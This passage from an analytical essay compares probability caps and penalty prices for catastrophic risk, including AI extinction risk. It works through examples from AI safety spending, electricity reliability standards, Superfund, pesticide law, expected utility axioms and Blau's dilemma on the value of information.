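| Price of a catastrophe | Best path |
|---|---|
| Below 100 | Fast |
| 100 to 400 | Medium |
| 400 to 1,111 | Slow |
| Above 1,111 | Stop |

The society may have chosen a cap that implies a price of 400 because it distrusts its probability estimates, not because it overvalues the catastrophe. If the true probabilities are twice as high as estimated, moving from Slow to Medium adds 4 points of risk, and the price falls to 200, which equals the assumed loss.

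### The price in money

Suppose a society refuses to raise its risk of extinction from 1% to 2% for a gain of $10 trillion. The implied price of extinction is at least $10 trillion / 0.01, or $1,000 trillion, which is about $122,000 for each of 8.2 billion people. Now suppose it refuses the same gain for raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000. The added probability is nine in a million, so the implied price is at least about $1.1 million trillion, or $135 million per person.

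Jones values a life at $10 million. At that value, the extinction of everyone alive would be a loss of $82,000 trillion, and each percentage point of risk costs $820 trillion. A gain of $10 trillion would then justify about 0.012 percentage points of added risk, or one in 8,200. By this measure, the 1% cap implies a price about 80 times too low, and the one-in-a-million cap implies one about 14 times too high. The figures are rough, since $10 million is an American value and the total leaves out future generations. But they show that a cap that sounds cautious can put a very low price on a life if the forgone benefits are small.

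### How much Jones would spend

Jones starts with what people would pay to avoid a risk, then asks how much that money would reduce it. The $100,000 that each person would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death protects them for the rest of their life, so it can be spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, at 5% to 10% of income a year.

In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. They should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would by raising consumption. This gives

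s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where s is the share of output spent on safety and δ is the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a life, v, is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the society should spend nearly 2% of its output.

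In the full calculation, the effectiveness of spending changes with the amount spent. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's output would lower the risk to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. The table shows how the answer changes with the value of a life.

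| Value of a life | Share of output spent each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| $10 million | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |

The table, read from right to left, gives the price that a cap implies. A society that capped the risk at 0.67% would spend the same as one that valued a life at $10 million. By Jones's formulas, meeting a cap of 0.6% would take about 23% of output and imply a value of about $20 million per life. No amount of spending could meet a cap of 0.5%. So in this model, a small mistake in setting the cap causes a large mistake in the implied price. A mistake in setting the price does less damage, since tripling it from $5 million to $15 million lowers the risk by only 0.16 percentage points.

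The result depends on how well the spending works, which Jones had to guess because there are no data. He ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main assumptions at random from wide ranges. Average spending was 8.1% of output. Spending was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not probabilities that spending is worthwhile.

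Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises baseline spending from 15.8% to 29.5%. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States lost about 4% of a year's output in limiting a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not argue that this was the right amount. According to Gilson, Jones recommends spending at least 1% of American output, more than $310 billion a year, and says this is far above present spending. The study takes the development of AI as given, and separate models estimate how much risk faster growth and longer lives would justify.

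### Prices behind real limits

Electricity regulators derive limits from prices in much the same way. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) calculates how many hours a year demand for power should be allowed to exceed supply. A megawatt of new reserve capacity costs about £47,180 a year and saves customers about £16,950 in each hour of shortage, an average based on a survey of the payment people would accept for losing power. The extra megawatt is worth building as long as expected shortages total more than 47,180 / 16,950, or 2.78 hours a year, which implies a cap of about 0.03% of all hours.

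Other plausible costs and values in the same document give standards of 0.9 to 6.4 hours. Ireland's standard was 8 hours. If new capacity cost the same there, that would imply customers valued their power at about £5,900 per megawatt-hour, roughly a third of the British figure. According to Ecorys' *The value of lost load for electricity in the Netherlands* (2022), European Union law now requires any country that wants to intervene to secure its supply to calculate a standard from at least the cost of new capacity and the value customers place on their power.

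The American hazardous waste programme, Superfund, uses a limit on an exposed person's lifetime cancer risk, usually one in 10,000, among other standards for deciding which sites to clean up. In *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1997) divided the cost of cleaning up each of 145 sites by the number of cancer cases the cleanup would prevent. The median was $384 million per case prevented, compared with a standard value of a life of $5 million at the time.

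The price is so high because the limit applies to the risk to an individual, who may be hypothetical, regardless of how many people are exposed. One site in Sunnyvale, California, accounted for 652 of the 731 expected cancers. Cleaning up only sites that cost less than $5 million per case would have prevented at least 704 of them. The same limit on risk therefore implied very different prices at different sites.

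A critic in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* objects that cancer is a poor measure of what the programme achieves. Mining sites, for example, are among the most expensive, and the main concern there is often nerve damage from lead. Counting such harms would lower the price, but Viscusi and Hamilton estimate that cleaning up only the sites that cost less than $100 million per cancer case averted would still protect more than 100,000 of the 113,000 nearby residents exposed to unsafe levels of non-cancer risk.

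### When the benefits change

As long as conditions stay the same, a planner can replace a cap with a penalty rule, which subtracts a fixed price times the probability of disaster from the benefit. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) uses this method to plan landings on Mars. The program sets a price on failure and finds the best plan at that price. It raises the price if the plan is too risky and lowers it if the plan is safer than necessary. A higher price never leads to a riskier plan, so the search usually settles within 10 to 30 rounds.

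Ono and colleagues still state the requirement as a cap, because the people responsible for space missions usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure and find a penalty arbitrary. Before the Mars rovers landed, operators checked that Spirit had more than a 91% chance of landing safely and Opportunity more than a 96% chance.

The two rules respond differently when the benefits change. Suppose one society in the four-path example has a 1% cap and another has a penalty rule with a price of 500. Both choose Slow. The table shows what happens if the benefits of every path double or shrink to a quarter of their size.

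| Benefits | Choice under the 1% cap | Price the cap implies | Choice at a fixed price of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Slow | 400 to 1,111 | Slow |
| Doubled | Slow | 800 to 2,222 | Medium |
| Quartered | Slow | 100 to 278 | Stop |

The cap fixes the maximum probability of catastrophe and lets the implied price vary, while the penalty rule fixes the price and lets the probability vary. If the loss from a catastrophe has not changed, the penalty rule is more consistent, because it rules out taking a 1% risk for a trivial gain. But it doesn't limit the risk, so if the benefits became ten times larger, a society using it would choose Fast and accept a 10% chance of catastrophe. Anyone who doubts the estimated benefits, or the price, has a reason to prefer the cap. Some climate economists use a penalty rule of this kind, called cost-risk analysis.

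Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, propose a compromise in which the cap rises with the expected reward. Their example is a robot submarine collecting samples in the oceans of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. A strict fixed cap keeps the submarine away from obstacles even when the best samples lie beside them, and a loose one lets it risk a collision for a sample that is only slightly better.

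In the four-path example, the society could allow 0.1 percentage points of risk for every unit of benefit. Slow would then qualify with the original benefits, and Medium would qualify if the benefits doubled. But the rule still picks the path with the largest benefit within the limit. It would choose a path with 36 units and a 3.6% risk over one with 35 units and almost no risk, so it has the same problem as the loose cap.

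### What expected utility theory requires

Arzac shows that anyone who accepts the axioms of expected utility theory should not use a fixed cap. Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Suppose that a society with a 1% cap prefers Slow to Medium, and then learns that the technology has only a one-in-four chance of working. If it fails, there is no benefit and no danger on either path. Medium now has a risk of 0.75% and an expected benefit of 4.5 units, compared with 0.25% and 2.5 units for Slow. Medium now meets the cap and has the higher expected benefit, so the society switches to it. This violates independence, because failure has the same outcome on both paths and so should not change which one the society prefers.

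The economist Harry Markowitz had already worked out what the axioms allow. If an investor cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and accepts the axioms, there must be a constant c, which Arzac takes to be negative, such that the investor maximises

E(W) + c × P(W < s),

where W is final wealth and s is the level below which the investor is ruined. This is a penalty rule with a price of −c. It is also ordinary expected utility, with a utility of W at or above s and W + c below it, so utility drops suddenly at the point of ruin.

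Mixing two options averages both their expected wealth and their probabilities of ruin, so their mixtures lie on a straight line on a chart of expected wealth against the probability of ruin. By the independence axiom, an investor who is indifferent between two options is also indifferent between all their mixtures, so each indifference curve is a straight line. The axiom also makes these lines parallel, so the price of disaster, which is their slope, is the same everywhere.

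With ruin set at $80,000, portfolio B has $7,000 more expected wealth than portfolio A, but its probability of ruin is about 4.9 percentage points higher. An investor who chooses A is implicitly putting a penalty of at least $144,000 on ruin, on top of the money lost, which is more than the $100,000 the investor started with. Arzac shows that an investor with such a penalty refuses every fair bet that could cause ruin, but always puts at least a little money into a favourable one. Below the ruin level, the same investor seeks risk, as Roumasset's desperate farmers do.

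*Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility* (Diecidue and Van De Ven, 2008) extends the idea by adding the probabilities of reaching and missing a target to expected utility, which again amounts to a utility function with a jump. None of this applies to people who reject the axioms, for instance because they think no gain can make up for extinction.

Some choices made under a cap are not the best at any price. In an example of Arzac's with two risky assets, the investor has three portfolios to consider:

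| Portfolio | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Half in each asset | 35% | 0.89 |
| Two thirds in the first asset | 55% | 0.97 |
| All in the first asset | 75% | 1.12 |

A cap of 60% selects the middle portfolio, but no price of ruin would lead an investor to choose it. The middle portfolio beats the safest one only if the price is below 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4, and the riskiest portfolio beats the middle one at any price below 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75.

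## Whether a cap can lead to dominated choices

No price of ruin would justify Arzac's middle portfolio, but it is safer than one of its rivals and more profitable than the other. It would be worse if a cap led someone to choose an option inferior in every respect. This cannot happen when the cap covers the whole probability of ending below a fixed level and the planner knows that probability. It can happen when the cap covers only part of the risk, or when the planner replaces the probability with a formula based on the mean and variance.

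### Why a cap on the total risk is safe

Option Y first-order dominates option X if, for every level of outcome z,

P(Y ≥ z) ≥ P(X ≥ z),

and the inequality is strict for at least one z. In the four-path example, a version of Slow with the same 1% risk and a benefit of 12 units instead of 10 would dominate Slow. Slow does not dominate Stop, because it has a better chance of reaching 10 units but a smaller chance of reaching zero.

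Arzac credits the economists Massé and Morlat with the basic result about dominance, which they called the principle of absolute preference. Y dominates X exactly when everyone whose utility never falls as wealth rises considers Y at least as good as X, and some consider it better. Cautious and bold investors can therefore agree to reject X.

Now suppose a cap limits the probability of ending below a level s to α, and X meets it. Since Y has at least as high a chance of reaching s,

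P(Y < s) ≤ P(X < s) ≤ α,

so Y meets the cap too. The cap never excludes Y while admitting X. Y also has the higher expected value, because the difference between the two averages is the sum, over all levels z, of the differences in the chance of reaching z. None of these is negative and some are positive. (*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) proves the weaker statement that Y's expected value is at least as high.) A planner who looks for the highest expected value within the cap will therefore never choose X when Y is available. The same holds for a limit on VaR, which is the same constraint, and *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) accordingly lists the combination of mean and VaR as consistent with first-order dominance.

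The proof works only if a disaster is defined as a low final outcome. Suppose a fifth path had a 2% probability of catastrophe and a benefit of 300 units. It would end at 300 units without a catastrophe and 100 with one, so it would dominate Slow, which ends at 10 or −190. A 1% cap on the probability of catastrophe would still exclude the fifth path and admit Slow. Someone who thinks nothing can make up for extinction will reply that the units are wrong and that a catastrophe belongs below every other outcome. The fifth path would then not dominate Slow, and the proof would hold again.

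### Counting only part of the risk

Suppose a society without advanced AI faces a 5% chance of extinction from pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. Developing AI would add a 2% risk but reduce the existing risk to 1%, for instance through faster vaccine development. The total would fall from 5% to about 3%, yet a 1% cap on extinction caused by AI would forbid developing it. If developing AI also brings at least as much benefit as not developing it, the cap leaves the society with a dominated option. A 4% cap on extinction from all causes would instead allow AI and rule out the alternative.

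The example depends on the assumption that AI removes 4 percentage points of other risk. If AI reduced the other risks only to 3.5%, the total risk would be about 5.4%, and the society would be right to refuse. A developer has a motive to exaggerate such side benefits, and the society may have other ways to prevent pandemics. These are good reasons for a regulator to demand strong evidence before counting the reduction, but not to ignore the reduction when the evidence is strong.

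The Delaney Clause in American food law provides a real case. It prohibited food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, and it also covered pesticide residues that become concentrated in processed food. For raw crops, the law let the Environmental Protection Agency weigh risks against benefits. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) found that the agency had used the clause to refuse new, weakly carcinogenic pesticides but never to withdraw an old one. This protected the market share of older products that posed greater risks. The report also found that banning fungicides one at a time could sometimes raise the total cancer risk, because farmers might switch to something as bad or worse.

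The committee compared several rules for 28 pesticides. Allowing no risk in processed food, and withdrawing the same pesticides from the raw crops, would remove about 55% of the estimated cancer risk from residues. Allowing each pesticide a risk of one in a million on each crop, with raw and processed food counted together, would remove 98% and revoke only 32% of the legal permissions. The looser limit did better because it applied to more of the risk. The committee expected the real reductions to be smaller under both rules, but thought the comparison would hold.

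According to *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* in Resources, the courts rejected the EPA's view that the Delaney clause allowed a negligible risk. A 1996 law then set a common standard, which Turner (2011) describes as a cancer risk of no more than one in a million from residues in raw and processed foods.

Assessing one product at a time is another kind of partial accounting. Two useful chemicals can each meet a 1% cap but together exceed it, as with the two AI developers. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, treats this as a failure of a different kind of dominance, which requires that a plan at least as good as another in each of its parts be at least as good as a whole, if the parts do not affect each other. To avoid such conflicts, the regulator would have to consider at once every chemical that anyone will ever want to use, which is impossible. Dividing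 the cap into shares makes the task manageable, but the regulator must then set the shares before knowing which chemicals will be most useful.

### Ties and Roy's ratio

Roy's pure rule, which only minimises the probability of disaster, never ranks a dominated option above one that dominates it, but it can rank the two equally. Suppose a version of Stop had the same 0.1% risk and a benefit of 5 units instead of none. It would dominate Stop, but the rule would rank them equally. Pav concedes that the rule is merely "not inconsistent" with dominance. Breaking ties by expected value solves the problem, since a dominating option has either a lower probability of disaster or the same probability and a higher expected value.

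Roy's ratio, (μ − d) / σ, has a more serious fault. The table shows two invented portfolios for an investor who starts with $100,000 and counts anything below $80,000 as ruin.

| | Portfolio M | Portfolio N |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of $70,000 | 10% | 0% |
| Chance of $90,000 | 0% | 10% |
| Chance of $100,000 | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of $300,000 | 0% | 10% |
| Mean | $97,000 | $119,000 |
| Standard deviation | $9,000 | $60,400 |
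| Roy's ratio | 1.89 | 0.65 |

N dominates M, since it gives at least as good a chance as M does of reaching every level. N can't end in ruin, while M does one time in ten. But the large prize counts against N, as it did against portfolio C, and M's ratio is almost three times N's.

A cap can go wrong in the same way if the investor calculates the probability of ruin with the formula for normal returns. Under that formula, a 5% cap requires expected wealth to be at least 1.64 standard deviations above $80,000, which is $94,800 for M and about $179,000 for N. The investor would accept M, whose actual probability of ruin is 10%, and reject N, which has no chance of ruin. The dominance proof covers only caps on the actual probability, not on an approximation.

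The same problem can arise with less unusual portfolios. *A Sharper Ratio* (Smetters and Zhang, 2014) repeats an example by the finance researcher Stewart Hodges in which two assets each have seven possible returns, starting at −25%. They differ only in the highest return, which has a 1% probability and is 35% for one asset and 45% for the other. The Sharpe ratio is 0.500 for the worse asset and 0.493 for the better one. Fund managers can also raise their Sharpe ratio by adding options and similar contracts to a portfolio.

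The ratio can still rank investments correctly when returns are not normal. Smetters and Zhang show that it does so if the returns all follow the same fat-tailed curve, such as the one in the heating-oil example, and differ only in mean and spread. But they also prove that no formula based only on the distribution of returns can rank every possible investment correctly for investors with different attitudes to risk. Dominance ranks only the investments on which all these investors agree, and the ranking of the others depends on each investor's preferences.

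### Refused at 1.01%, allowed at 0.99%

A rule can respect dominance and still require choices that are hard to defend. Suppose one path has a 0.99% probability of catastrophe and a benefit of 10 units, and another has a 1.01% probability and a benefit of 1,000. A society with a 1% cap must choose the first. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200 units, the second path's extra 0.02 percentage points of risk add only 0.04 units to the expected loss, and nobody could measure so small a difference in probability.

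Bordley and Pollock trace this problem to the fact that the choice made under a cap often doesn't depend on what must be given up for safety. Their example is a beam, such as part of an aircraft wing, that must be as light as possible while keeping the probability of bending too far under a cap. The cap leads to the same width whatever the material's density, although widening the beam uses much more fuel when the material is dense. An engineer who weighed safety against fuel would make the beam wider when the material is light.

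Defenders can reply that limits in law and engineering work this way everywhere. Bordley and Pollock themselves list applications of chance constraints in energy, water supply, insurance and chip manufacturing. A fixed limit also saves effort. The National Research Council complained that the zero-risk rule drew the EPA into long disputes over whether a substance was a carcinogen, whereas permitting a small risk would let it concentrate on the pesticides that mattered. Ten pesticides, on 15 foods, accounted for almost 80% of the estimated risk.

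The common use of fixed limits shows that they are workable, but not that they give the right answer near the limit. The people who set a limit can, however, weigh the losses it would cause when they choose the number. Arzac notes that advocates of chance constraints accept this, and he recommends working out the best option at every possible cap before choosing one. Refusing the path at 1.01% is then a drawback of not reopening the question in every case. That drawback is tolerable if a typical refusal gives up a few units, and much less so if it gives up 990.

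Another defence is that a fixed cap is less vulnerable to self-serving estimates. Suppose the firm that would build the Fast path claims a benefit of 35 units instead of 25. Fast's expected value rises from 5 to 15, which beats Medium's 12, so a society that maximises expected value accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe because of one inflated number. A 1% cap would rule out Fast whatever benefit the firm claimed.

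The cap, however, gives firms a stronger motive to understate the probability. If a path's true risk is 1.2%, understating it by 0.2 percentage points gets the path approved under a 1% cap, while the same lie adds only 0.4 units to its expected value. Risk estimates leave a lot of room for understatement. The National Research Council warned that the choice of assumptions could change the estimated cancer risk of a pesticide by a factor of ten, and the EPA responded by choosing assumptions that were unlikely to understate the risk. So a cap resists manipulation only if someone other than the applicant estimates the probability or the applicant has to follow a fixed method.

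Replacing a fixed cap with a rule that ignores small differences in risk can make preferences cyclic, a problem the fixed cap doesn't have. Suppose a regulator prefers the safer option unless the risks differ by less than 0.5 percentage points, in which case it prefers the option with the larger benefit. Three paths have risks of 1%, 1.4% and 1.8% and benefits of 10, 11 and 12. The regulator prefers the second path to the first and the third to the second, but also the first to the third. Stefánsson proves that any rule of this kind violates transitivity if it sometimes lets benefits make up for a small increase in risk.

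### The axioms a cap breaks

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. A cap is compatible with the first two if the society also has some way of ranking the options the cap excludes. But a cap violates independence, as when the society with a 1% cap switched from Slow to Medium because the technology had only a one-in-four chance of working.

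A cap also breaks continuity. Suppose the possible outcomes are 18 units of benefit, 10 units and catastrophe. Continuity requires some gamble between 18 units and catastrophe to be exactly as good as 10 units for certain. Under a 1% cap, a gamble with a 1% chance of catastrophe is allowed and has an expected benefit of 17.8 units, so it is better than 10 units. Any gamble with a higher chance of catastrophe is forbidden, so it is worse. So no gamble is exactly as good as 10 units. Arzac points out that no utility function can represent such preferences.

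Bordley and Pollock cite a review by Fishburn and LaValle, who concluded that continuity is the only one of the four axioms that a rational person could defensibly reject. Such a person might consider any chance of disaster infinitely worse than none. But this doesn't justify a 1% cap, because someone with that view would accept only options with no risk, and all four paths carry some. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) offers a different reason to put survival first. It treats the priority as a consequence of how one evaluates a process that can end permanently, rather than as a personal preference.

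The debate over the precautionary principle raises the same issue. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that a rule favouring the option with a sufficiently lower chance of catastrophe conflicts with a version of continuity. Boyer (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, objected that the continuity condition is doubtful because catastrophes and ordinary benefits may not be comparable. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* shows that the conflict remains without comparability if someone finds a sufficiently riskier option acceptable in even one case where the precautionary rule applies.

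The paper suggests starting with the trade-offs. The decision maker keeps every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one reasonable set of probabilities and values, then uses a more cautious rule to choose among them. If the loss in the four-path example could be anywhere from 200 to 500 units, the first step leaves Medium and Slow, and a rule that favors the safer option selects Slow. A cap reverses this order, so it can exclude an option that is best on every reasonable estimate.

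How much this matters for a public rule depends on what one expects of the rule. The axioms describe the preferences of a single consistent agent, whereas a law has to bind people who disagree about the value of a catastrophe. They may find it easier to agree on a 1% cap than on a price for extinction, but the price implied by the cap then varies between decisions. Tossing a coin between two paths can also be better than taking the best path that meets the cap.

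## New information and changed plans under a cap

Suppose the society in the four-path example caps the probability of catastrophe at 2%. Medium has a 3% risk, so the best path the society can choose outright is Slow, with a 1% risk and a benefit of 10 units. It could also toss a coin and take Slow on heads and Medium on tails. Before the toss, the probability of catastrophe is the average of 1% and 3%, or 2%, and the expected benefit is the average of 10 and 18, or 14 units. The toss meets the cap and has a higher expected benefit than Slow, so a society following the rule would choose it.

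If the coin lands on tails, the society faces a 3% risk, and the cap forbids the planned path. The rule therefore lacks dynamic consistency, meaning that the plan it recommends at the start may not be the one it recommends when the later steps arrive. The same can happen whenever a society learns something between making a plan and carrying it out.

### Choosing by lottery

If the society applies the cap afresh after each toss, it will keep tossing and never start on either path. After tails it may not take Medium, but it may toss again, because a new toss has a 2% risk. After heads it may take Slow, but a new toss has a higher expected benefit. A society that foresees this will ignore the coin and take Slow.

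Under a cap, the best choice in theory is often a lottery between options, which optimisation specialists call a randomised solution. In Arzac's example, the portfolio chosen under a 60% cap was a middle one, with a 55% probability of ruin and an expected wealth of 0.97. A coin toss between the safest and riskiest portfolios has the same probability of ruin but a higher expected wealth of 1.005.

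Maximizing expected value never requires a coin toss, because the average of two options can't be better than the better one. With a loss of 200 units, Slow is worth 8, Medium 12 and the toss 10, so the society would take Medium. Before the coin lands, a 2% risk is the same whether it comes from the technology or the coin, so someone might still defend the toss. But a safety limit normally applies to the project that goes ahead, and few regulators would accept the excuse that a coin could have picked a safer one.

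### A free test that lowers the expected benefit

A regulator that bans decisions by coin toss still can't sensibly ban tests. Suppose a project has a benefit of 18 units and a 1.5% risk of catastrophe, so the same 2% cap permits it, and that stopping it brings no benefit and no risk. Someone offers a free test, which has a 10% chance of showing that the risk is really 6% and otherwise shows that it is 1%, so the average is still 1.5%. After a bad result the cap forces the society to stop, so taking the test lowers the expected benefit from 18 units to 0.9 × 18, or 16.2. A society that wants the largest expected benefit within the cap would turn the test down.

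Free information never hurts an expected-value maximiser, who can always ignore it, but someone bound by the cap does not have that option. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200 units, a 6% risk has an expected loss of 12, which is less than the benefit of 18. An expected-value maximiser would therefore carry on whatever the test showed, so the test would have no value. If the loss would exceed 300 units, stopping after a bad result is better, and the test is worth having.

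Defenders of the cap can fairly say that the figure of 16.2 leaves out the test's effect on risk. The test lowers the probability of catastrophe from 1.5% to 0.9% and gives up 1.8 units of benefit, or 300 units per catastrophe avoided, which may be well worth it. But both probabilities meet the cap, so the rule compares the options only by their benefit. A developer who follows the rule therefore has a reason not to run the test, and a regulator who wants it has to require it separately.

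### Blau's dilemma

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found this problem in the basic model of chance-constrained programming. Decision analysts measure the value of information by how much it improves the expected result. A sample, such as a survey or a test, has an expected value of sample information (EVSI), and complete knowledge has an expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Normally neither is negative, and perfect information is worth at least as much as a sample. In Blau's example,

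0 > EVSI > EVPI,

so a sample was harmful and perfect information was worse.

The same ordering holds for the project above if the society can choose between a weaker test and perfect foresight. The weaker test has a 1% chance of showing a 6% risk and otherwise shows about 1.45%. With perfect foresight, the society knows whether the project will end in catastrophe, so it stops the project in 1.5% of cases.

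| Information | Expected benefit under the 2% cap | Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit minus expected loss (200 per catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1.5% | 15 |
| Weaker test | 17.82 | 1.44% | 14.94 |
| Perfect foresight | 17.73 | 0 | 17.73 |
| Original test | 16.2 | 0.9% | 14.4 |

The rule judges by benefit alone. By that measure, the weaker test lowers the benefit by 0.18 units and perfect foresight lowers it by 0.27. So the society would refuse to find out, even for free, whether its project will end in catastrophe. When the loss from catastrophe is also counted, perfect foresight is worth 2.73 units.

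Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced the method, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They complained that Blau had gone from results in one model to broad philosophical objections that he only sketched. They had a point about the breadth of his objections, because the anomaly depends on how the planner writes the constraint. It arises when the cap applies separately to each possible test result, but not when the cap applies once, to the average over all results, since the society may then carry on whatever the test result. Eisner, Kaplan and Soden had already distinguished the two versions in 1971. But most people would expect a safety limit to apply to each result separately.

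Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) broadened the criticism in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, comparing chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner pays a stated cost to make good a shortfall after it happens. A cap and a recourse cost may lead to the same plan without being economically equivalent. Suppose the heating-oil company pays 1 unit for a barrel bought in advance and 20 for an emergency barrel. It should add to its stock until the probability of a shortage falls to 1/20, which gives the same 116,400 barrels as a 5% cap. If the emergency price rises to 100, the company should stock 123,300 barrels, but the 5% cap still gives 116,400. Hogan and colleagues also found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and they called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

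In their 1983 *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”*, Charnes and Cooper argued that their critics had based a general indictment on a simple artificial example and had analysed it wrongly. Hogan and colleagues' *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) dismissed this as a side issue that did not affect their conclusions. The point about economic equivalence doesn't depend on any one example, and LaValle's rigorous analysis confirmed the anomaly about information in 1986. The critics' claim that chance constraints were of limited value for computation is less convincing, given how many engineers still use them.

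Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) derives the value of a sample for a planner who doesn't fully know the probability distribution. For chance constraints, it uses a utility function that trades cost against the probability of a violation, and the value of information then behaves normally. LaValle's *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) objects that maximising this utility is not equivalent to the original problem with its cap, so this result does not refute Blau. In the same issue of the journal, Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* uses one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

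Blau and LaValle were right that the anomaly is real. Jagannathan's trade-off removes it, but a planner who adopts the trade-off no longer has a cap.

### A 1% cap, fifty times over

A society that survives one dangerous decision also has new information, and may feel entitled to apply its cap again to the next. If each of 50 decisions carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. A society that applies a 1% cap to each decision in turn would approve all 50, although the same cap would rule them out as a single package.

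| Number of decisions | Total risk if each is at 1% | Risk each may carry if the total is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.020% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.010% |

The oil company with 20 depots had a similar problem, but it could divide its cap among depots it already knew about. A society rarely knows how many dangerous decisions it will face or how large the benefits of each will be.

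A cap on total risk is much stricter than one renewed at each decision. If the society has to choose among the four paths 50 times, even choosing Stop every time adds up to a 4.9% risk, so it can't meet a total cap of 1%. Under a total cap of 10%, it can choose Slow 6 times and Stop 44 times, for a benefit of 60 units if it survives. Under a 1% cap renewed at each decision, it could choose Slow every time, for a benefit of 500 units if it survives.

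### Carrying the allowance forward

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system step by step, can explain these reversals. Its central idea is the state, the least information a planner needs to choose the next step well. For a dam that sells electricity, the state may be just the water level. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) show in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* that the water level is not enough once there is a cap on the probability of failure at the end. When the planner first solves the problem, the cap applies to the probability averaged over all the water levels that might follow. When the planner solves it again later, one of those levels has occurred, and the same cap must hold from that level alone.

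Carpentier and colleagues call keeping the cap unchanged a naive modelling choice. The plan becomes consistent again if the state also includes the probability distribution of water levels, but that distribution is too large to compute with in practice.

Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, found that one extra number is enough for each cap. It can be read as the probability of failure that the plan still allows. Call it z. News may raise or lower z by some amount v, provided the average change is zero:

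z(next) = z(now) + v, with E[v] = 0.

At the end, z must be at least 1 if the failure has happened and at least 0 if it has not. In the coin example, z starts at 2% and becomes 3% after tails or 1% after heads. Medium meets the 3% allowance, so the original plan does not change. In the example with the test, z can rise to 6% after a bad result if it falls to about 1.56% after a good one, and the society keeps its 18 units of benefit.

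Carpentier and colleagues (2022) tested this on a simulated dam. Over 12 periods the operator sells electricity at known prices while the inflow of water varies at random, and the dam must have a 90% chance of ending with at least its starting volume of 10 units. One method put a fixed price of 62.4 on missing the target, and its plan met the target in 90.3% of 10,000 simulations. When the same plan started in period 3 with only 5 units in the dam, it met the target in 83.3% of simulations. The method that tracks the allowance, restarted from the same point with a fresh 90% requirement, met the target in 90.2% of simulations but earned 87.7, compared with 92.0 for the fixed-price plan.

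The original plan allows a higher risk when the water is low and offsets it with a lower risk when the water is high. The allowance carried forward to that point would therefore have been about 17%, not 10%, so the 83.3% doesn't mean that the fixed price failed. In some simulations the plan drops the target altogether and releases as much water as possible.

Tracking the allowance takes more computation, because the planner also has to decide how it will change after every possible piece of news. More seriously, the allowance can grow when the news is bad. In the test example, a regulator would have to explain that a project may run a 6% risk under a 2% cap because its safety test went badly.

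For repeated decisions, the allowance works as a risk budget. A society that starts with 2%, takes a 1% risk and survives has (0.02 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 1.01%, left. Unlike a renewed cap, this limits the total risk, but past risks can block better projects later. If the society uses 1.9% on an early project with a small benefit and survives, it has about 0.1% left and must refuse a later project with a 0.5% risk and a benefit of 1,000 units, even though the early risk is over and can't affect what happens next. The society also has to decide in advance what period the budget covers, and near the end of that period it has a reason to use whatever is left on trivial gains.

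### Committing in advance

A society can instead adopt a plan at the start and bind itself to carry it out. It then keeps the 14 units from the coin toss and the 18 from the project, because the cap applies only once, to the average risk. The drawback is that the society must carry out the plan even after bad news. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of showing a 20% risk and otherwise shows no risk. The average risk is 2%, and a project that passed the cap on that basis would go ahead even if the test showed 20%. The only justification would be that the project would have been harmless had the test come out differently. Decision theorists call this a violation of consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

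Commitments are also hard to keep. A later government can repeal the law, and would have a good argument for doing so after learning that the risk was 20%. And a plan cannot specify a response to news that nobody foresaw, which may be the most important kind.

### Nested risk measures

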